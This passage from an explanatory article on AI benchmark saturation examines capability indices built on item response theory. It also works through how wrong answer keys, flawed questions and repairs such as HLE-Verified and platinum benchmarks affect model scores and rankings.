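Models that took several tests link those tests on one scale. Suppose an old model scores 95% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one, while a new model scores 88% on the medium test and 50% on a hard one. If all three slopes are 1, the formula puts the new model 2 units above the old one, because ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2. For the test each model hasn't taken, it predicts that the old model would score 12% on the hard one and the new model 99% on the easy one. The easy test can no longer rank new models, but it still helps to place old and weak ones on the same scale.

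Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Like BenchPress, the method needs only total scores. The formula explained an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

They also tested the scale against an outside measure, METR's estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of these estimates, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond scores alone.

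Epoch AI, where several of the researchers work, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 component benchmarks. The index uses arbitrary units, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer statistical model that gives every language model except those two a 90% interval, the range that contains its true position with 90% probability.

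The slopes show why one test cannot cover the whole scale. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI, and about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. On ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of 145.4, moving from 143 to 148 points raises the expected score from 38% to 63%, but moving from 160 to 165 raises it only from 96% to 98%.

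### What a single scale assumes

The formula reduces each model to one number. Results from different tests largely agree. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 among 15 benchmarks with enough models in common. Tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, were no more strongly correlated than tests of different kinds.

The exceptions can still matter. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that combines text and images. Hofmann and colleagues found a more serious failure when they estimated a single ability across all six of their benchmarks. Amber-6.7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell during training, but its estimated ability on that test rose under the combined IRT model. They went back to a separate scale for each benchmark.

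Scores from different sources may also not be comparable. When Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard, they found that ability estimates differed systematically between the two ways of running the test. Ho and colleagues take many scores from outside sources with varying set-ups, so part of the difference between two models may come from the set-up.

The basic formula assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%, but wrong answer keys lower the maximum. If they limit a test to 95% and a model scores 94%, the formula with a slope of 1 puts the model 2.8 units above the test's difficulty. A formula with the correct ceiling would put it 4.5 units above. Harder benchmarks can partly correct this error if the model has taken them.

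A benchmark's weight in the fit also depends on how many separate scores are entered for it. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. By the same logic, entering MMLU's 57 subjects separately would give it far more weight than a test entered as a single score.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof". It has no maximum value and can keep rising as long as researchers add harder tests. But Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The best models' results on GPQA Diamond no longer count towards those four.

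Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest, very hard benchmarks are probably too high, since few models have done well on these tests yet. Estimates at the top of the scale therefore depend on the tests with the least evidence. In late 2025 the ten most capable models spanned only about 0.2 units, or four to five months of progress at the rate of 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured.

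## What repairing or hardening questions does to saturation

Harder tests extend a scale upwards, but they take time to write, so the owners of an ageing benchmark may prefer to fix its existing questions. Moore and Diana distinguish between detecting a flaw, improving the question, and improving the measurement. Success at one does not guarantee success at the next. In one experiment they describe, a system built on GPT-4o revised 20 macroeconomics questions. Reviewers judged 17 of the revised questions free of flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content.

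Only test results can show whether a repair improves the measurement. Repairs can raise or lower scores. Removing a giveaway makes a question harder, while correcting a wrong answer key gives marks back to the models that answered correctly.

### Correcting the keys of a nearly saturated test

Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. Model A picks the actually correct option on 97% of the questions and model B on 98%. Their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options.

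On a question with a wrong key, a model that picks the right answer loses the mark, and a model that errs has a one in three chance of picking the keyed option. The expected scores are

A: 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03/3 = 92.2%

B: 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02/3 = 93.1%.

Correcting the 50 keys raises the scores to 97% and 98%, a gain of almost five points for each model, but hardly changes the comparison between them. Before the correction, B leads by 9.3 marks and the two models are marked differently on about 47.2 questions, so its lead under McNemar's test is 9.3/√47.2, or 1.36 standard errors. After the correction, the lead is 10/√48.8, or 1.43 standard errors. Both are well short of the 1.96 needed for significance.

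The next table compares this repair with other versions of the same test.

| Version of the test | Score of A | Score of B | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions have wrong keys | 92.2% | 93.1% | 1.36 |
| Those 50 questions deleted | 97% | 98% | 1.40 |
| Those 50 keys corrected | 97% | 98% | 1.43 |
| 50 questions have two correct options instead | 94.7% | 95.6% | 1.12 |
| 50 sound, much harder questions instead | 94.4% | 95.9% | 1.71 |
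| All 1,000 questions sound and much harder | 45% | 55% | 4.45 |

The gap reaches 1.96 standard errors at about 1,870 questions if they are sound and of the original difficulty, and at about 2,080 if 5% of the keys are wrong. Correcting the keys therefore helps about as much as making the test 11% longer. Fewer than 200 of the harder questions are enough. The 45% and 55% in the table are the scores the Rasch model predicts for these two models on questions that match their ability.

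Wrong answer keys do little harm to this comparison because both models lose the same marks. Questions with two correct options do more harm. If each model picks one of the two at random, the question adds noise and no information about ability. Repairing 50 such questions would raise the gap from 1.12 to 1.43, as much as making the test about 60% longer would, but still short of 1.96.

Real models share many of their mistakes. If the models' true results had a correlation of 0.5, correcting the answer keys would move the gap from about 1.9 to 2.0. The gap would then just reach significance, but only because it was already close to the threshold.

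The example also assumes that both models match wrong keys equally often, but a model that has memorized the benchmark may reproduce its mistakes. Land found that one leading reward model (a model that grades other models' answers during training) agreed with 78% of the labels the analysis had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. The likely cause is contamination or training aimed too closely at the benchmark. On a test with 5% wrong keys, a difference that large would be worth two points, twice the true gap between A and B, so correcting the keys could reverse the ranking.

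Corrections to a benchmark also tend not to reach copies of its labels. As Land points out, builders of new benchmarks copy labels from older ones, so a mistake can survive in the new benchmarks after someone corrects the original.

### Removing disputed questions

Two studies from 2026 removed disputed questions and compared the results before and after. The one with the larger audit, *From Small to Large*, tests twelve models on medical multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 questions without seeing any model's answers: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models missed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve solved. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined the 136 objections and upheld 125.

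Removing those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The models stayed in the same order, except that DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had tied at 86.83%, now differed by 0.31 points. Part of the rise was inevitable because the audit concentrated on questions that models had got wrong. The stable order is more informative, although both reviewers were language models and no clinician had confirmed their objections.

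*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) compares two ways of getting an answer when a model's reasoning stops early. Removing 140 questions with doubtful answer keys raised one method's average advantage over the other from 4.1 to 4.4 points, and the number of comparisons with a clear winner stayed at 21.

Removing badly written questions had a larger effect on rankings in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, moving Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first. The scores also show whether the spread among the five best of the ten models changed.

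| Questions | Best score | Fifth-best score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.8% | 83.2% | 4.6 points |
| Without questions that have two or more writing errors | 96.1% | 92.7% | 3.4 points |
| Random sets of the same size | 91.6% | 87.2% | 4.4 points |

The top five models scored closer together on the cleaned questions than on random sets of the same size. But chance variation also shrinks as scores approach 100%. The gap divided by its standard error is only about 3% larger on the cleaned set than on the random ones, so cleaning barely changed how hard the leading models are to separate.

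The cleaned set also has a larger share of questions from student exams. The random sets probably had the same mix of benchmarks, since the best model scored almost four points higher on them than on the full collection. But the judges may have rejected more of the difficult questions within each benchmark, which alone could raise scores on the remaining questions towards the ceiling.

### Revised versions of HellaSwag and MMLU

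Balepur and colleagues also ran their checks on three revised benchmarks: GoldenSwag, MMLU-Redux and MMLU-Pro. Chizhov and colleagues made GoldenSwag, a version of HellaSwag meant to have better grammar and distractors. For MMLU-Redux, Gema and colleagues had 14 experts recheck a sample of MMLU.

| Benchmark | Found online | Share of the 19 writing rules broken | Average accuracy of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
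| HellaSwag | 0% | 42% | 78% |
| GoldenSwag | 0% | 44% | 84% |
| MMLU | 45% | 12% | 79% |
| MMLU-Redux | 44% | 12% | 81% |
| MMLU-Pro | 24% | 15% | 63% |

Both repairs raised accuracy. GoldenSwag did much of what it was meant to do. The judges found more than one correct answer in 4% of its questions, down from 18% in HellaSwag, and options of unequal length in 43%, down from 52%. But grammatical mismatches between stem and options rose from 68% to 79%, and Balepur and colleagues suspect that the automated filtering caused the increase.

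The repaired tests are also closer to saturation. If all questions are alike, item information is proportional to p(1 − p), which falls by 22% when accuracy p rises from 78% to 84%. Better questions may make up for this with higher discrimination, but discrimination would have to rise by about 13% for GoldenSwag to match HellaSwag. For MMLU-Redux, a rise of 4% would be enough. Average accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether either rise happened.

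Correcting the answer key can change MMLU scores only by a limited amount. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) checked 373 MMLU questions against the expert labels in MMLU-Redux and found flaws in only nine, or 2.4%. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. Its automatic signals, which use the probabilities that models give to each option, caught only two to four of the nine.

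Experts can introduce errors too. A team at MIT rechecked 100 high-school mathematics questions from MMLU-Redux and agreed with 99 of the labels. In the remaining case, an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder than MMLU, and average accuracy on it is 63%, compared with 79% on MMLU. This makes p(1 − p) about 40% higher, so each question could provide considerably more information about a model's ability. However, some of the difficulty appears to come from faulty options. The judges found implausible distractors in 17% of MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 7% in MMLU, and distractors that are correct answers in 22%, compared with 10%.

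One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The correct answer is "zero", but a language model added the distractor "does not change", which means the same thing. Models split between the two options, so accuracy falls even though the question is no harder to solve.

If models always split evenly between two correct options, the additional questions of this kind would account for about 6 of the 16 points. This estimate is rough because MMLU-Pro also has a different selection of questions, and judges agree poorly with people on whether a question has a single best answer. A judge that examines ten options also has more chances to mistake a wrong one for a right one. Still, lower accuracy alone is poor evidence that a revised benchmark separates models better.

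Having language models rewrite the questions does not solve the problem yet. Balepur and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and a Qwen model rewrite TruthfulQA questions, given the writing errors the judges had found in them. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%. But the judges found a new error in 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions, and no errors in only 26% to 32%. Nobody checked the new errors by hand, so some may be false alarms.

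### Failures hidden behind wrong keys

The best argument for repairing a saturated benchmark is that bad questions can conceal models' real mistakes. Once models score about 95%, people often assume that the remaining errors come from flaws in the benchmark, and they stop using the benchmark. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025), by the MIT team that rechecked MMLU-Redux, tested this assumption on samples from 15 older benchmarks.

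Platinum benchmarks are existing benchmarks revised so that a perfect score should be possible. To make them, researchers gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model missed. They corrected the answer if it was wrong but the question was sound, and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

| Sample | Questions removed or relabelled | Share of model errors due to bad questions or labels |
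|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 30 of 300 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 of 300 | 48% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 2 of 270 | 5% |
| Winograd (pronoun puzzles) | 5 of 200 | 10% |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 0 of 200 | 0% |

On GSM8K, the models made an average of 10.1 errors before cleaning and 5.2 after, so about half of the apparent errors were real. In the earlier example with models A and B, about 63% of A's apparent errors come from wrong keys. An evaluator who looked only at the score could not tell these from real errors.

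Once researchers have fixed or removed a benchmark's faulty questions, the remaining errors are the model's, and they can look for patterns in them. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that some models gave the wrong answer when a question asked which of two events happened second. They generated more questions of this type, and three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. The tests date from January 2025 and are weak evidence about current models, but they show that researchers can still use a benchmark to find weaknesses after its scores have stopped rising.

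Repairing questions can also change how models rank. According to Truong and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before the revision and the second-highest after it. This is the strongest evidence against treating bad questions as harmless noise.

The repair corrected a misleading result, but the revised test still has trouble ranking the strongest models. In Vendrow and colleagues' cleaned sample of 274 questions, DeepSeek-R1 made one error, and 15 of the other 23 models made six or fewer. A paired test cannot detect gaps of five questions or fewer, so the sample cannot separate DeepSeek-R1 from any of those 15, although it can show that some of the other eight are worse.

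The logical deduction puzzles are a simpler example. A computer program generated them, and the researchers found no bad questions among the 200 in their sample. Half of the 24 models solved every one. A better answer key could not separate those 12 models, because none of them had lost a mark.

The inspection could have missed some flaws, since nobody checked questions where every model's answer matched the key. A perfect score is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because a model that makes no errors on 200 questions could still have a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. Separating a very reliable model from an almost perfect one therefore takes many more questions.

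### How much wrong keys could matter on GPQA Diamond

If 5% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a model that always chooses the true answer scores 95%. Models that cluster at that score may look as if they have stopped improving when only errors in the key are keeping their scores from rising.

A high score limits how many faulty questions can be lowering it. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, so it lost marks on only about seven of the 198 questions. At most about seven questions can be faulty in a way that lowers the model's score, unless it has memorized some of the wrong answers.

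*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* reports a small check of individual questions. On two of the 198 questions, all seven model runs chose the same option, which differed from the key. The researchers examined three questions by hand, including one of those two. Of these three, one probably has a wrong key, one is ambiguous, and one lists the same distractor twice. The researchers warn that agreement among models is a reason to review a label but does not prove it wrong, because models can share a gap in their knowledge. The medical audit supports this caution. The objection to the key survived review in 59 of the 94 questions that no model solved and on which at least eight of the twelve models agreed on another answer.

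Repairing the question with the wrong key and the ambiguous one could raise a model's score on GPQA Diamond by at most one point. The repeated distractor should not affect a model that knows the answer. The top three models on Vals AI's list are within 0.75 points of each other, and all three would probably gain from the same corrections. Three questions are far too few to estimate an error rate. But even if all seven of GPT-6 Astra's lost marks were due to errors in the benchmark, correcting them would give that model a perfect score and leave it no room to improve.

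### Humanity's Last Exam as a replacement

Humanity's Last Exam addressed saturation with new and much harder questions. On Phan and colleagues' official leaderboard, the best score in late November 2026 was 54.8% (95% interval about ±2 points) and the fifth-best was 44.5%. Under Akhtar and colleagues' formula, those scores give a saturation index of 0.34, up from 0.22 in their study, which moves the benchmark from low to moderate saturation. The top models' scores still differ clearly, but the second, third and fourth are within 0.4 points of each other.

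How saturated the benchmark looks depends on which models a leaderboard includes. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* uses only the 2,158 questions without images. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led it with 55.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the two are effectively tied.

FutureHouse, a research organisation, used human reviewers and AI tools to analyse the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that published literature contradicts about 29% of them or shows them to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check every answer fully.

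The organisers' method of selecting difficult questions probably made this worse. They received more than 70,000 submissions and sent the 13,000 that leading models answered incorrectly to human reviewers. A question with a wrong key usually passes such a filter, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. If 5% of the submissions had wrong keys and all of these passed, they would make up about 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%. The reviewers would then have to find most of them.

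*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt at a repair. Experts and language models checked all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 without changes, revised and rechecked 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions affected only the written solution, which is not used in scoring.

One faulty question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each token. The question was how often a token is accepted if the same model does both. The original answer was less than 100%, because different hardware operations can produce slightly different numbers. In theory the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the correct answer is exactly 100%.

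The researchers then tested the same models on the original and repaired versions, using only questions without images. Moore and Diana recommend a similar experiment instead of removing flawed questions. The last two columns cover only the questions whose text or answer changed.

| Model | Full set, original | Full set, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
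| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model gained 8 to 12 points on the full set, and the order stayed the same except for one broken tie. The repair narrowed the gap between the top two models from 1.5 to 1.4 points, and the gap between first and last from 20.5 to 19.2. As in the invented example, correcting the questions changed the scores a lot but the differences between them only a little.

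After the repair, most models did better on the changed questions than on the test as a whole. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on them but 29% overall. This fits the explanation that some questions got into the benchmark because their official answers were wrong, and were not especially hard. Alternatively, the repair may have favoured answers that models tend to give, since Zhai and colleagues used language models to check answers and propose corrections, though experts made the final decisions.

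The repair did improve the measurement of calibration error, which is the gap between a model's stated confidence in its answers and its actual accuracy. When the answer key is wrong, a model that is confident and correct looks overconfident. After the repair, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 on the full set and from 63 to 28 on the changed questions.

The repair also gives a rough estimate of the original test's ceiling. The gains on the full set are about a quarter of those on the changed questions, so about a quarter of the questions must have had faulty text or a faulty answer. Even a perfect model would probably lose most of those marks, which puts the ceiling at perhaps 75% to 80%. A score of 55% is therefore closer to the ceiling than it looks. The estimate ignores any faults among the uncertain questions, which would lower the ceiling further.

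In April 2025 the test's organisers finalised the set at 2,500 questions, after removing errors that the public had reported and questions that were easy to answer with a web search. They drew some of the replacements from a reserve. Model scores stayed about the same.

The Center for AI Safety, which developed the benchmark with Scale AI, now also maintains a version called HLE-Rolling. Its September 2026 release includes a year of corrections and replaces some easy questions with harder ones from an unpublished set. The organisers expect researchers to switch to HLE-Rolling when leading models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original. The corrections raise that ceiling, and the harder questions make models take longer to reach it.

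### Soundness and saturation in combination

A test can be saturated or unsaturated whether its questions are sound or flawed, and the next table gives an example of each combination. The evidence is weakest for the sound, unsaturated example, the repaired questions from Humanity's Last Exam, because language models helped to check them and newer models may score much higher on them. The table includes GSM8K, which asks for short answers rather than a choice between options, because its errors are the best documented among the saturated tests.

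| | Saturated | Not saturated |
|---|---|---|
| Sound questions | Logical deduction puzzles: no flaws found in 200 questions, and 12 of 24 models had a perfect score in early 2025 | Repaired questions from Humanity's Last Exam: experts approved each correction, and seven models scored 43% to 53% in early 2026 |
| Flawed questions | Original GSM8K: 27 of 300 sampled questions needed removal or a new answer, and leading models scored about 95% in early 2025 | Original Humanity's Last Exam: about a quarter of the questions without images had a faulty text or answer, and the best score was 54.8% in November 2026 |
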